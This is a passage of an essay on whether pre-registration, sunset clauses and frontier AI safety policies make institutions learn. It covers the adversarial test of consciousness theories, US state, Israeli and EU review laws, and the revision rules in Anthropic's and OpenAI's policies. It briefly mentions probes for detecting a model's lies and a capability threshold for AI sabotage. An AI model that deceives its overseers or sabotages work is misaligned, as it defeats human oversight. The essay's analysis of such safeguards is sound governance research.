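The missing second burst was the worst result for workspace theory. None of the 655 prefrontal electrodes showed the predicted pattern. The same analysis found it at ten electrodes elsewhere, so the method could detect it. For integrated information theory, the main problem was the lack of lasting synchrony. The team tried a second measure of synchrony, which gave workspace theory some support. They labelled that result exploratory, which kept it from replacing the registered one unnoticed.

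Tononi and two colleagues replied in the paper's supplement. They accepted that the results had not confirmed the synchrony prediction, but thought this was probably because only 12 electrodes were in the early visual areas, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex. They added that the synchrony might occur at lower frequencies than they had predicted, and that the final analysis had included electrodes that the registered plan would have excluded.

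Workspace supporters responded in *GNW theoretical framework and the 'Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace'*, where they emphasised the burst when an image appears and argued that the experiment couldn't test their most central predictions. Those predictions concern the difference between what people consciously see and what they don't, and everyone in this experiment could see the images clearly.

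Both replies have some merit. Twelve electrodes are very few, and the protocol had left the comparison between seen and unseen images to a second experiment. But the workspace camp had agreed beforehand that a missing burst at the end would count against the theory, so it is late to treat that prediction as peripheral. The camp also says in its reply that the first burst came in the predicted window of 200 to 800 milliseconds, but the registered window was 300 to 500, which is narrower and therefore harder to hit.

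By Lakatos's idea of progress, Tononi's side has a better claim to an extension, because its explanation can be proved wrong. If too few electrodes were the problem, synchrony should appear when researchers record more densely from the early visual areas. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026), which Tononi co-wrote, sets out further tests of both theories in monkeys and mice. If the synchrony is missing there too, Tononi's side will find it much harder to blame the electrodes again.

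The neutral researchers gave no overall verdict and invited readers to weigh the evidence themselves, partly because the plan had no formula for combining results of different importance from different instruments. *Protocol for investigating the warping of spatial experience across the blind spot*, from another adversarial collaboration, describes an attempt to supply one. In that project, the supporters of each theory register their predictions, and a planned Bayesian analysis compares how well the theories predicted the data.

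In September 2023, before the paper appeared in *Nature*, 124 researchers signed a letter in which they called integrated information theory pseudoscience and argued that the experiment had not tested the theory's fundamental claims. Ferrante's team had acknowledged part of this problem in advance. They could test where in the brain each theory placed consciousness, but supporters could revise the location (Lakatos's belt) and keep the mathematics (his core).

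Svet and Perera Molligoda Arachchige (2026) also point out in *Beyond Cortical Signatures* that other theories of consciousness share some of the two theories' predictions, so a test of one of those predictions counts for or against a whole group of theories. Backers of an AI safety agenda could have the same trouble. If a probe detects lies, that is evidence that deception leaves some trace in a model's activations, but several rival accounts of the trace may predict the same score.

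Hakwan Lau, a neuroscientist who reviewed the study for the journal and helped to write the letter, told The New York Times that the results didn't seem to have affected the theories. Anil Seth, who admired the study, said the best one could hope for was that "other people may change their minds". As an abandonment condition, the plan had claims, observations, thresholds and neutral judges, but no action, because neither camp had promised to do anything if its theory failed. The plan did make the failures hard to deny, which is useful to a student choosing a laboratory or a funder choosing between proposals, even if Dehaene and Tononi never change their minds.

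### When the theory is too weak to test

*Is Preregistration Worthwhile?* (Szollosi et al., 2020) argues that pre-registration addresses the wrong problem. We can learn about a theory from a statistical test only if the theory implies what the test should show. When the link between theory and test is weak, a researcher can register a guess, follow the plan perfectly and learn almost nothing about the theory. Registration also adds little when the link is strong, because other people can work out the right analysis from the theory itself. Szollosi and colleagues also see no reason to expect pre-registration to lead to better theories.

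A laboratory could pre-register the prediction that its probe will score lies higher than honest answers, then confirm it using only lies from role-play. The pre-registration would be genuine and the statistics sound, but the probe might only have learned to recognise fiction.

Daniël Lakens replies that pre-registration has a narrower purpose, which is to let other people judge how severely a researcher has tested a claim. The quality of the claim is a separate matter. On this view, complaining that pre-registration doesn't improve theories is like complaining that an audit doesn't improve a company's products. Lakens and colleagues also reject the idea that researchers should pre-register everything. Exploratory work doesn't test a prediction, so they recommend that researchers keep an open notebook and record each decision as they make it.

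I think Lakens is right about what pre-registration is for, but Szollosi's objection still matters if we hope it will improve research taste. Haeffel, who supports Registered Reports, also calls greater openness necessary but not sufficient. Early review may help more than a registry does, because a reviewer can ask what a result would show about the theory while there is still time to change the experiment. With an abandonment condition, someone needs to ask what a result would show about the agenda before anyone argues over the threshold.

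### Machine learning

Machine learning researchers have their own version of p-hacking. Suppose a laboratory builds ten probes, each with a true detection rate of 80 per cent, and tests each one on 100 lies. If their errors are independent, the best of the ten will score about 86 per cent on average, purely by luck. If the laboratory reports only that probe, readers will overestimate it. Researchers can also inflate their results by training from many random starting points and reporting only the best run, or by tuning their own method carefully and a rival's hardly at all.

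The field already has a partial remedy, which is to keep some of the data as a test set and use it only at the end. This works if researchers test only once, but they often test, adjust and test again, so the test set gradually becomes part of the training. An outside group can prevent this by keeping the test set private and limiting how often each team may submit.

Pre-registration is still rare in machine learning. The NeurIPS conference hosted workshops in 2020 and 2021 where reviewers judged proposals without results, and researchers ran their experiments after their proposals were accepted. In *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (2023), Jake Hofman and colleagues proposed a short form for studies that build predictive models and tried it with a small group of researchers. Machine learning doesn't yet seem to have a comparison of results with and without pre-registration like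 the ones in psychology.

Pre-registration may be harder to enforce in machine learning than in medicine. A machine learning researcher can often run an experiment in an afternoon, see the result and then register a prediction, whereas a medical researcher can't secretly run a five-year trial before registering it. Most machine learning researchers also use public datasets and models that anyone can run, so few could show that they wrote their plan without access to the data.

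Researchers could show that they didn't know the results when they registered their plan if the data didn't exist yet. A laboratory could register its probe, threshold and code, and an outside group could then test the probe on lies it had newly written or on a model released after the registration. Researchers can also make predictions about work they don't control, as Stephen Casper did when he published forecasts about an interpretability paper and later scored them.

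## Do sunset clauses make governments review and learn?

A sunset clause is stricter than most abandonment conditions because a legislature that ignores the expiry date loses the law, while a scientist who ignores a pre-registered plan risks some embarrassment. But sunset clauses seldom state what the law was supposed to achieve or what result would count as failure.

A sunset clause changes who has to win a vote. To repeal a permanent law, its opponents in Congress need a bill that both chambers pass and the president signs, so supporters who control either chamber or the presidency can usually keep the law in force. If the law has an expiry date, its supporters need a bill to renew it, and opponents who control any one of the three can usually end the law by blocking renewal. *Temporary Legislation* (Gersen, 2007) reports that Elbridge Gerry made this argument in the First Congress, when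 members debated whether a tax on imports should expire.

An expiry date strengthens a law's opponents whether or not the law works. In 1994, Congress banned certain assault weapons for ten years. Some members later proposed making the ban permanent, but it lapsed in 2004 without its opponents having to show that it had failed.

A review clause doesn't shift power in this way, because anyone who wants to change the law after the review still has to win a vote. *Sunset Clauses and Post-Legislative Scrutiny* (Molloy, Mousmouti and De Vrieze, 2022) explains that legislators often combine sunset and review clauses so that a review takes place before the law expires. They may also add a monitoring clause, which requires officials to collect data while the law is in force. Without one, reviewers may find that nobody recorded the information they need.

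### The case for temporary laws

The US Constitution lets Congress fund the army for no more than two years at a time. Alexander Hamilton defended this rule in the *Federalist Papers*, arguing that it would make legislators regularly consider whether the country still needed an army, and that each vote would give the opposition a chance to warn the public.

Gersen extends Hamilton's argument to new risks, such as terrorism after the attacks of September 2001. Legislators who have to act quickly know little about the danger or which measures will work. If they pass a temporary law, they can act at once and decide again when they know more. They can also experiment more freely, since a mistaken measure will expire unless they renew it.

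The legal scholar Sofia Ranchordás makes a similar case for laws about new technology in *Sunset Clauses and Experimental Regulations* (2015). Ranchordás argues that temporary rules can be compatible with legal certainty if legislators design them well, despite the common objection that people cannot plan if the rules may soon disappear. An experimental regulation applies a rule to a limited group or area for a limited time, which lets officials compare the people under the rule with everyone else. An ordinary sunset clause doesn't allow this comparison because the law applies to everyone until it expires.

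In *Lasting Legislation*, Kysar (2011) disputes the main claim made for sunset clauses and argues that they do not tend to give legislators better information or more flexibility. Gersen, who favours temporary laws for new risks, admits that they may be easier to pass than permanent ones and may get less scrutiny at renewal. A bad policy that would have failed as a permanent law could therefore pass as a temporary one and be renewed repeatedly.

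### The American states

Colorado passed the first modern sunset law in 1976, and 35 other states followed within five years. Most of these laws scheduled state agencies and licensing boards for review, usually every four to twelve years. Daniels reports in *Termination, Innovation and the American States* that states had closed 271 agencies and boards by 1982. By January 1989 the total was about 325, according to a 1990 survey by the political scientist Richard Kearney. So states closed about 45 a year in the first six years and about eight a year after that. Legislators may have closed the easiest boards first, or may have lost interest.

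Closing agencies didn't necessarily make government smaller. Florida ended 90 agencies under its sunset law but created 104 new ones. Kearney also described many of the closed boards as redundant or no longer functioning, so the number of closures doesn't show how many working boards closed.

Kearney found that 12 of the 36 states had repealed or suspended their sunset laws. Some had used them a good deal, with Illinois ending 50 agencies and Arkansas 28 before dropping the process. Most of the states that dropped it had part-time legislators with few expert staff, who struggled to carry out serious reviews. Keith Hamm and Roby Robertson had earlier found that states with weak legislatures were also more likely to adopt sunset laws. The laws appealed most to legislatures that needed help overseeing their agencies, but the deadlines added work without adding staff.

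Reviews can also cost more than they save. *Sunset Commissions* (Center for Effective Government, 2006) reports that South Carolina ended its sunset programme in 1998 after finding that the reviews cost far more than the state gained by closing programmes. In a 2001 survey it describes, 32 of the 45 states that replied had tried a sunset process, and only 16 of them still had one. The Mercatus Center, however, found that only five states had repealed their sunset laws by 2014. The totals depend on what counts as a sunset law and on whether a law that nobody applies counts as repealed. South Dakota, for example, suspended its law in 1979.

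These states had in effect tested their own sunset laws, and many dropped them when the results were disappointing. This is arguably the clearest example of policy learning in the episode, but an expiry date didn't cause it.

### Texas

Texas has kept its sunset law since 1977 and has a permanent Sunset Advisory Commission to run it, made up of ten legislators and two members of the public, with a professional staff. As an agency's sunset date approaches, the agency evaluates itself, the staff investigate it and publish a report, and the Commission holds a public hearing and votes on its recommendations. Legislators then consider a bill to continue the agency, usually with changes.

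The Sunset Advisory Commission's *Sunset in Texas* (2025) reports that the Commission had carried out 603 reviews by September 2025. Texas had abolished 42 agencies and programmes outright and had merged or transferred another 54, so outright abolition followed about 7 per cent of reviews. The share of agencies abolished is harder to work out, because the Commission has reviewed some agencies several times and the law does not allow the state to abolish others.

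In the most recent case, an agency expired but its work continued. The Sunset Commission's review found that the Texas Lottery Commission had been passive in important parts of its job and had no clear vision for its future. Legislators passed neither of the two bills that would have continued the agency, so it expired on 1 September 2025. But they passed a separate law that moved the lottery to the state's licensing department, adopted many of the review's recommendations and gave the lottery its own expiry date in 2029. The review clearly influenced what replaced the agency, but whether the review also caused the agency's end is less clear, because the lottery was already controversial.

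Changes to surviving agencies are better evidence of learning than closures are. One Commission review found that Texas was still regulating alcohol under laws largely unchanged since 1935, and legislators then cut the types of licence and permit from 75 to 36. Since 2001, legislators have enacted 80 per cent of the Commission's recommended changes to the law, but this rate is less impressive than it looks because ten of the Commission's twelve members are legislators and can avoid recommending what their colleagues would reject.

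The Commission also says it has returned $17 for every dollar the state has spent on it since 1985, but that figure relies partly on forecasts. In 2025 the Commission expected its latest reviews to save $135 million over five years, a saving that depended on the prison system moving inmates through rehabilitation programmes faster. An independent check of whether earlier forecasts came true would be more convincing.

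It is also hard to tell how much of the improvement is due to the threat of expiry. The Sunset Advisory Commission's *Final Results of Sunset Reviews 2024-25* (2025) lists 12 entities in the latest round, nine of which could not be abolished. The Commission reviewed those nine anyway and told four river authorities among them to improve their planning and contracting. If those reviews were as useful as the others, the improvement may be due more to Texas's trained staff and regular schedule than to the expiry dates. The dates may still help indirectly, by making legislators take the whole process seriously.

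Deadlines also attract lobbyists. *Is the sun setting on the Texas sunset law?* explains that because legislators must pass a bill to save an agency, other people try to attach their own proposals to it. When the Public Utility Commission came up for renewal, its bill became a fight over deregulating telephone companies. The article quotes Libby Linebarger, a state representative who wanted to abolish the process, as saying she "never saw so many alligator shoes and $600 suits" as during a sunset review. An industry has a strong reason to lobby when its regulator comes up for renewal, but the people the agency protects may not know the deadline is approaching.

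An expiry date also binds a legislature only until legislators vote to change it. In 2023 a bill in the Texas Legislature moved the expiry date of the state's Higher Education Coordinating Board from 2025 to 2029, the date now on the Commission's schedule. There may have been good administrative reasons for the change.

### Israel's temporary laws

American sunset laws mostly apply to agencies. The best evidence about other kinds of temporary laws comes from Ittai Bar-Siman-Tov's study of how Israel's parliament, the Knesset, had used them since its first term in 1949. Advocates of experimental government hope that legislators will use temporary laws to try out a policy, learn from the results and then decide whether to keep it. Bar-Siman-Tov wanted to know whether this happened.

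Temporary laws rose from 3.49 per cent of all legislation in the first Knesset to 15.41 per cent in the nineteenth, which sat until 2015. *New Study Explores Relationship Between Temporary (Sunset) Legislation, Better Regulation, and Experimentalist* (Bar-Siman-Tov, 2017) reports that most of the temporary laws studied had expired, which contradicts the common view that legislators nearly always renew them. The findings also challenged the link between temporary laws and better regulation, and Bar-Siman-Tov describes a significant gap between what scholars say such laws are for and how the Knesset used them.

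These findings are compatible, because a law can expire without anyone learning from it. The need for it may have passed, as with a rule about a single event, or a new government may have had other priorities. Counting expired laws therefore shows that sunset clauses can end policies. To find out whether they led to learning, we would need to know what information legislators had at each deadline and whether it affected their decision.

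The journalist Ze'ela Kotler Hadari (2020) describes some of those decisions in *The political turmoil*. One temporary provision let security guards take their work guns home. Ministers had extended it repeatedly for five years, and campaigners who blamed such guns for deaths in the home complained that nobody had collected data on its effects. Kotler Hadari reports that a Supreme Court judge asked the state's lawyer, "How long does a temporary provision remain temporary?" Israel declared a state of emergency in 1948, and the Knesset has renewed it every year since.

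Even when officials produce data, legislators may have no time to use it. Bar-Siman-Tov told Kotler Hadari that members of the Knesset sometimes see the figures for the first time on the morning of the debate. He and his colleagues also found 68 temporary laws whose wording left their duration unclear. He proposes that every temporary law include an evaluation clause specifying what data the government must collect and how often it must report. He would also let only the Knesset, not a minister acting alone, extend a law.

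Another reason for governments to like temporary laws is that they are easier to pass. *The Legisprudential and Political Functions of Temporary Legislation* (Bar-Siman-Tov and Harari-Heit, 2019) reports that in the Knesset, government bills with sunset clauses passed significantly more often than government bills in general. The clauses may not have caused all of the difference, since governments may add them to urgent bills that would have passed anyway. But some members said openly that they would support a law only if it was temporary. *An Experimental Test of Sunset Clauses* (Underhill and Ayres, 2022) cites earlier research that suggests bills with sunset clauses are also more likely to pass in the US Congress.

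In the United States, legislators can also use an expiry date to get around budget rules. President George W. Bush's 2001 tax cuts were due to end after 2010, but their supporters began trying to make parts of them permanent almost as soon as Congress had passed them, without waiting to see how the cuts worked.

### Why renewal is easier than approval

In *The slippery slope of rights-restricting temporary measures*, Motsenok, Steiner and colleagues (2020) ran an experiment to test whether people are more willing to renew a measure than to introduce it. They asked 1,206 Israelis whether the security service should be allowed to use physical force when questioning terrorism suspects. Some read that this would be a new policy, while others read that it had already been in force for between six months and five years. The new policy was approved by 59.2 per cent, while 74.8 per cent approved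 extending the existing one.

Participants had no information about whether the existing policy had worked, and how long it had been in force made no clear difference. They were also about as willing to make it permanent as to extend it for a limited time. Some may have assumed that nobody would propose an extension unless the policy had been useful. That would be a reasonable guess in ordinary life, but it means a renewal vote can make an untested policy look tested.

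A further experiment tested whether an expiry date makes a policy easier to accept. When 395 people could reject the policy, approve it permanently or choose one of three temporary periods, 43.8 per cent chose a temporary period and 17.5 per cent chose permanent approval. They tended to pick the shortest period available. When the shortest was six months, 12.6 per cent chose one year, but when the shortest was one year, 32.5 per cent chose it. So they seem to have wanted a compromise and to have given little thought to how long it would take to find out whether the policy worked.

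These were members of the public answering a survey about one very controversial policy, and legislators may behave differently. But together the two results suggest how a policy could become permanent without ever winning majority support as a permanent policy. Opponents accept it because it is temporary, then find it easier to renew than to end. An AI safety agenda could follow the same path if a sceptical funder agrees to a two-year trial and then treats the work's existence as a reason to renew it.

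A fixed date works best for learning if legislators set it for when they expect useful evidence to exist. Australia applies the same ten-year limit to nearly all the detailed rules that officials make under its Acts. Molloy and colleagues report that a review found this scheme effective overall. It usefully clears out old rules, but ten years can't be the right time to evaluate all of them.

### Review clauses in the European Union

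The European Union relies more on review clauses. Many of its laws require the European Commission, which proposes and helps enforce them, to report by a set date on how they are working. *Closing the regulatory cycle?* (2016), by Ellen Mastenbroek, Stijn van Voorst and Anne Meuwese, examined 216 of the Commission's evaluations from 2000 to 2012 and found that they covered only some of the EU's major laws and varied widely in quality.

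The European Court of Auditors, the EU's independent audit body, was more positive in *Ex-post review of EU legislation* (2018), which judged the Commission's review system to be well managed on the whole. But many review clauses were unclear about what the Commission had to produce, and the Parliament and the Council, which pass EU laws, seldom responded formally to its reports. Even a thorough review can change nothing if nobody has to respond to it. Texas avoids this problem because its legislators have to vote soon after they receive the report.

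The EU AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, follows the European model. It has no expiry date. As adopted, its Article 112 requires the Commission to carry out several reviews, including these:

| Due | What the Commission must assess |
|---|---|
| Once a year | Whether to change the lists of banned practices and high-risk uses |
| August 2028, then every four years | Whether to add new areas to the high-risk list, and whether to change the transparency rules or the system of supervision |
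| August 2029, then every four years | How the Act is working as a whole |
| August 2031 | How well enforcement has worked |

The Act specifies the evidence for its review better than most review clauses do. The full evaluation must cover the resources of national regulators, the penalties they have imposed and the state of the technical standards that companies use to comply, but the Act sets no threshold for any of these. If regulators are badly understaffed in 2029, the Commission must report this, but it need not propose a change in the law unless it thinks one is necessary.

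In November 2025, well before the Act's first full evaluation, the Commission proposed delaying the main rules for high-risk systems, which were due to apply from August 2026. They would instead apply once the supporting standards were ready, and by December 2027 at the latest for systems in areas such as hiring and education. For AI built into products such as medical devices, the latest date would be August 2028, a year later than planned.

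The missing standards were a real problem because companies would have had to comply without knowing in detail how. Responding to that is a kind of learning, but about how to put the law into practice rather than whether it protects anyone. The delay also gives the Commission less experience to review. If rules start in December 2027 and the Commission must report on the whole Act by August 2029, it will have about 20 months of experience with those rules instead of the three years in the original timetable. For AI in products, it would have only one year. Legislators who delay a law should ask whether to move its review date too, even though this will look like another postponement.

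### Expiry dates in American AI law

In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. When the measure met opposition in the Senate, Ted Cruz and Marsha Blackburn discussed a compromise that would have cut the period to five years and added exemptions. Blackburn then withdrew her support, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the measure. The shorter period was an offer to opponents, much like the temporary laws in the Knesset, and not an estimate of how long it would take to learn whether state laws did more harm than good.

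In September, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Congress has not passed. It would require developers of the most advanced AI systems to take part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it, and the department would have to use what it learned to recommend longer-term rules. This is closer to what Gersen had in mind, because the law would produce the information that legislators need at the deadline. But AI changes quickly, and a programme designed for the systems of 2025 might be out of date long before Congress had to vote on renewing it.

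Utah has already had to decide whether to let an AI law expire. Its Artificial Intelligence Policy Act took effect on 1 May 2024. Among other things, it required people in licensed professions, such as accountants and nurses, to tell clients when they were dealing with generative AI. The Act was due to expire on 7 May 2025, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Chatbots in Check*.

The Act also set up an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, with a "learning laboratory" programme for companies. The Utah Code (2024) requires the office to consult businesses and others about possible regulation and to report to a committee of legislators before 30 November each year. Utah therefore had a body whose job was to learn about the subject and a regular time for it to report, both of which most sunset laws lack.

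Utah legislators had to decide whether to keep the law in their early 2025 session, less than a year after it took effect and after only one annual report was due. They passed *Artificial Intelligence Revisions* (2025), a bill whose only stated effect was to move the repeal date to 1 July 2027. In the same session they passed a second bill that also extended the date, narrowed the rules on when businesses must disclose their use of AI, and protected businesses that make certain disclosures.

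The second bill is the better candidate for policy learning. Legislators changed the law's content soon after it took effect, and the approaching deadline may have made them do so sooner. But the Utah Legislature's summary of the bill lists the changes without giving reasons. Legislators may have found that the original rules annoyed people without informing them, or businesses may have complained about the cost. Learning and lobbying can lead to the same amendment, so outsiders can't tell which happened without a record of the evidence.

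In the older cases, expiry dates have reliably forced legislators to vote and have ended many agencies and temporary laws, but there is again much less evidence that they made legislators learn. Texas has the strongest claim to have learned from its deadlines, and it pays professional staff to investigate each agency and publish their findings before the vote. States with similar deadlines but weaker legislatures often gave up on them, and Israel's experience suggests that a date alone does little to produce an evaluation. None of these studies compares similar laws with and without expiry dates, so sunset clauses may help more than the record shows. Still, anyone who wants to learn from a deadline should probably spend more effort on deciding who will collect the evidence than on choosing the date.

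Utah will soon provide another test. The Utah Code's *Repeal dates* (2025) sets the Act to end on 1 July 2027, so the session that begins in January 2027 is the last regular one before the deadline. By then the office should have produced three annual reports. It could tell legislators how often businesses disclosed their use of AI, whether clients noticed and whether anyone acted differently as a result. If legislators keep, change or drop the disclosure rules because of this information, the expiry date will have helped them learn, whereas if they only postpone the date, it will have made them vote again without helping them learn.

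## What do frontier safety policies say about their own revision?

An AI company can rewrite its frontier safety policy whenever its leaders agree to, whereas Utah's legislators have to vote again to keep their AI law after July 2027. Capability thresholds in these policies set when the company changes what it does. The policies also contain review dates, amendment procedures and escape clauses, which allow the policy itself to be changed or suspended. A strict threshold gives little protection if these provisions let the company weaken it easily.

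The if-then form of these policies owes most to METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. In 2023, when it was still called ARC Evals, METR proposed that developers state which abilities they could handle safely with their current protections, and stop if a model went beyond them. Revision was a concern from the start, as METR also wanted each company to explain how it would keep changes to its policy from being rushed or opaque. Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023. Holden Karnofsky, who has since joined Anthropic, helped popularize the name "if-then commitments" with a 2024 essay for the Carnegie Endowment. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish such frameworks.

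### What Anthropic's thresholds trigger

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic still listed it as the current version on 2 December. Its four thresholds concern AI systems that could:

- help people with basic technical training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapon
- replace the rare experts whom a well-funded team would need to develop new ones
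- carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely, because people rely on them heavily and give them wide access
- automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams in fields such as weapons development and AI itself

For each threshold, Anthropic sets out its own plans separately from its recommendations for the whole industry. At the threshold for new weapons, it plans to extend its existing protections to more uses of its models and to advise policymakers on detecting such threats. Its much more demanding recommendation for the industry is that a developer should be able to argue convincingly that even well-funded attackers could not steal the model or get around its safeguards. This would probably require the fourth of the five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND. Anthropic says of its industry-wide recommendations that "we cannot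 commit to following them unilaterally".

According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, Anthropic promised in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability threshold. It replaced that promise in February 2026, in a rewrite that people still dispute. Anthropic now has to carry out its own plan when a model crosses a threshold, but it has promised to delay its work only in certain situations that depend on its competitors.

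### When is AI progress twice as fast?

Under its policy, Anthropic will treat the threshold for automated research as met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI has dramatically accelerated AI progress. The second condition requires the rate of progress to double, so that one year brings as much progress as two normally would.

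Anthropic illustrates this with a normal year in which developers use three times as much computing power and their algorithms become three times as efficient. The result is a 9-fold "effective scale-up", equivalent to using nine times the computing power. Doubling the rate of progress would fit two such years into one, giving a scale-up of 9 × 9 = 81-fold rather than 18-fold.

Making 81-fold progress in one year would require far more than twice the research. If computing power still only tripled, algorithms would have to become 27 times as efficient, which is three normal years of improvement in one. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a simple model in which researchers' labour and computing power for experiments matter equally. If that computing power does not grow any faster, tripling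 the pace of discovery takes 3² = 9 times the labour. This is why Anthropic says that doubling the rate of progress differs from doubling researchers' productivity. Its February wording could have meant either, and Anthropic clarified it in April.

In July, Anthropic decided when a doubling in the pace of AI progress would count. Progress must be twice as fast as Anthropic would have expected without much help from AI, and also twice the fastest pace it observed over at least three generations of models before AI contributed much. It must also be plausible that automated research accounts for much of the doubling, and likely that the trend will lead to still greater acceleration. Suppose the yearly scale-up would have fallen from 9-fold to 3-fold, but AI tools keep it at 9-fold. Two years at 3-fold give 9-fold, so AI has doubled the pace compared with what it would have been, but this would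 not count because models are improving no faster than before.

Anthropic's reason for the July change is sensible. It wants the threshold to mark the point where AI's improvement becomes self-reinforcing. But the change also makes the threshold harder to reach, and it came one week before 15 July, the date of the models that the company's next risk assessment covers. Outsiders can see when the change was made and how Anthropic explained it, but not what its staff then believed about their own pace.

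The measurement is also much less clear than the arithmetic. METR estimated Anthropic's acceleration from an index that combines many benchmarks. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR's main analysis found progress about 1.9 times as fast as before, but that other assumptions about how difficulty varies between tasks gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. Most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well. The same scores could therefore put Anthropic far below its threshold or well past it, depending on which assumptions someone chooses.

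### Who may change the policy

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the company's safety policy, propose changes to the policy. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outside trustees who help choose the board but cannot veto changes to the policy. Anthropic must list the changes in a changelog and publish the new version on or before the day it takes effect, so it need not give advance notice. Kydland and Prescott suggested a two-year delay for changes to economic rules. That would be far too long for AI, but even 30 days would give outsiders time to object.

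Anthropic's policy has no date on which the company must reconsider it. In a version from March 2025, Anthropic promised to re-examine all its capability thresholds whenever it moved to a new set of safeguards. Version 3.4 does not include that promise, but Anthropic has revised the policy often, publishing nine versions since 2023, five of them between 24 February and 8 July 2026.

Not all of these revisions make the policy easier to meet. In April 2026 Anthropic let the Trust request outside reviews of the company's risk assessments and approve the reviewers. In July Anthropic stopped promising to show fully unredacted assessments to all staff with regular clearance, and instead promised to show them to at least 200 employees.

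An older change is harder to classify, because Anthropic relaxed a standard it had just missed but gave a plausible reason for doing so. Its 2023 policy required it to test its models every three months, and in October 2024 the company disclosed that it had finished its latest tests three days late. It then extended the interval to six months, explaining that the shorter one had led to rushed tests. The three-day delay itself probably did no harm.

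### Reports and graded goals

Two regular publications partly make up for the missing review date. Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months. In each, it assesses the dangers from its models, says whether it thinks it has crossed any threshold, and explains why the benefits of going ahead justify the risks. It must also list where it departed from the safeguards described in the previous report.

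The second publication is the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public goals that Anthropic grades itself against. The company says these are not hard commitments, but hopes they will push it to do work that competes with commercial priorities. It may change the goals, though it will "strive to avoid" making one less ambitious just because it could not achieve it. This promise is unusually direct but weak, because Anthropic only has to try, and a company that lowers a goal can nearly always find another reason for doing so.

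One completed goal shows the Roadmap working at its best. In February 2026 Anthropic aimed to find ways around its chemical and biological safeguards at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find such weaknesses. It set a deadline of 1 January 2027 and said it was moderately confident of success. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company met the goal on 6 October, after comparing an automated system with the results of bounties that ran from April to September.

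That goal had an observation, a threshold and a date, and Anthropic has kept the original wording online, so readers can check whether the standard changed. Anthropic still judged for itself whether it had met the goal. Other goals will be harder to assess. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) describes a plan to produce a policy framework on the speed of AI development. Readers will easily see whether Anthropic publishes the framework on time, but they will disagree about whether it is any good.

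### What if a rival is less careful?

Anthropic promises to delay its work in two situations. Both involve a "highly capable" model, one that crosses the threshold for automated research. If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close to having one, it will delay until it can argue convincingly that catastrophic risk is contained or no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

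Neither promise covers a close race with a careless rival, which is probably the most dangerous case. Anthropic's reason is that if careful developers stopped while careless ones went on, the careless ones would set the pace. It adds that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other circumstances, but outsiders can't hold a company to a promise to consider something. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company did pause the general release of new advanced models in November while its safety measures caught up.

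If Anthropic judges that the industry is imposing a high level of risk, and defends its own work partly by arguing that rivals would impose the risk anyway, it must publish an analysis of how it compares with them and what it has done to warn the public. If that argument plays a major role in the decision to go ahead, the board and the Trust must both approve the Risk Report. These requirements resemble the penalty a government had to accept to overrule Lohmann's central banker, though the penalty for Anthropic is mostly embarrassment.

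The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has the opposite default, keeping safeguards in place unless OpenAI can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a model with the same dangerous abilities and without comparable protection. Even then, OpenAI may relax its safeguards only if this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is less specific, saying that the company's adoption of the framework's measures may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones.

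| | Anthropic, July 2026 | OpenAI, April 2025 | Google DeepMind, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who changes the policy | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose, and the board approves | An internal safety group recommends, the company's leaders decide, and a board committee can overrule them | No amendment vote, though internal councils oversee how Google responds to thresholds |
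| When | No fixed date | A review at least once a year | As Google's understanding of the risks improves |
| Notice before a change | None, but publication by the day it takes effect | No set period | No set period |
| If a rival is less careful | No promise to delay | Safeguards stay unless OpenAI confirms the rival's release and meets further conditions | Google may not adopt some measures |

The difference between Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies matters most when nobody knows what competitors are doing. Anthropic's promises to delay apply only if it has clear or strong evidence about competitors, and it expects that it often won't have enough. OpenAI needs such evidence before it may relax its safeguards, so without any it would have to keep to its standard. As written, OpenAI's escape clause is therefore stricter, though it helps only as long as OpenAI keeps it in the framework.

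OpenAI has already begun to rewrite that framework. In April 2025, when it had no model at "Critical", its highest level of danger, OpenAI said it expected to update the framework before it had one. It also promised to halt further development at that level until it had specified adequate safeguards. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported early evidence that Astra, a model then in preparation, might have reached Critical for cyberattacks. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported the rewrite the same day. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra was the company's first model at Critical.

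A capability threshold also served as a revision trigger here, because OpenAI had put off writing the rules for Critical models until it needed them. Waiting was reasonable, since OpenAI could not have known in 2025 which safeguards would work against a model like Astra. But waiting also meant that OpenAI would set the standard when it already knew what Astra could do and had a strong commercial reason to release it.

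### What governments require

Frontier safety policies began as voluntary documents. GovAI describes them as a foundation for later laws in California, New York and the European Union. These laws now limit how quietly a company can change its policy.

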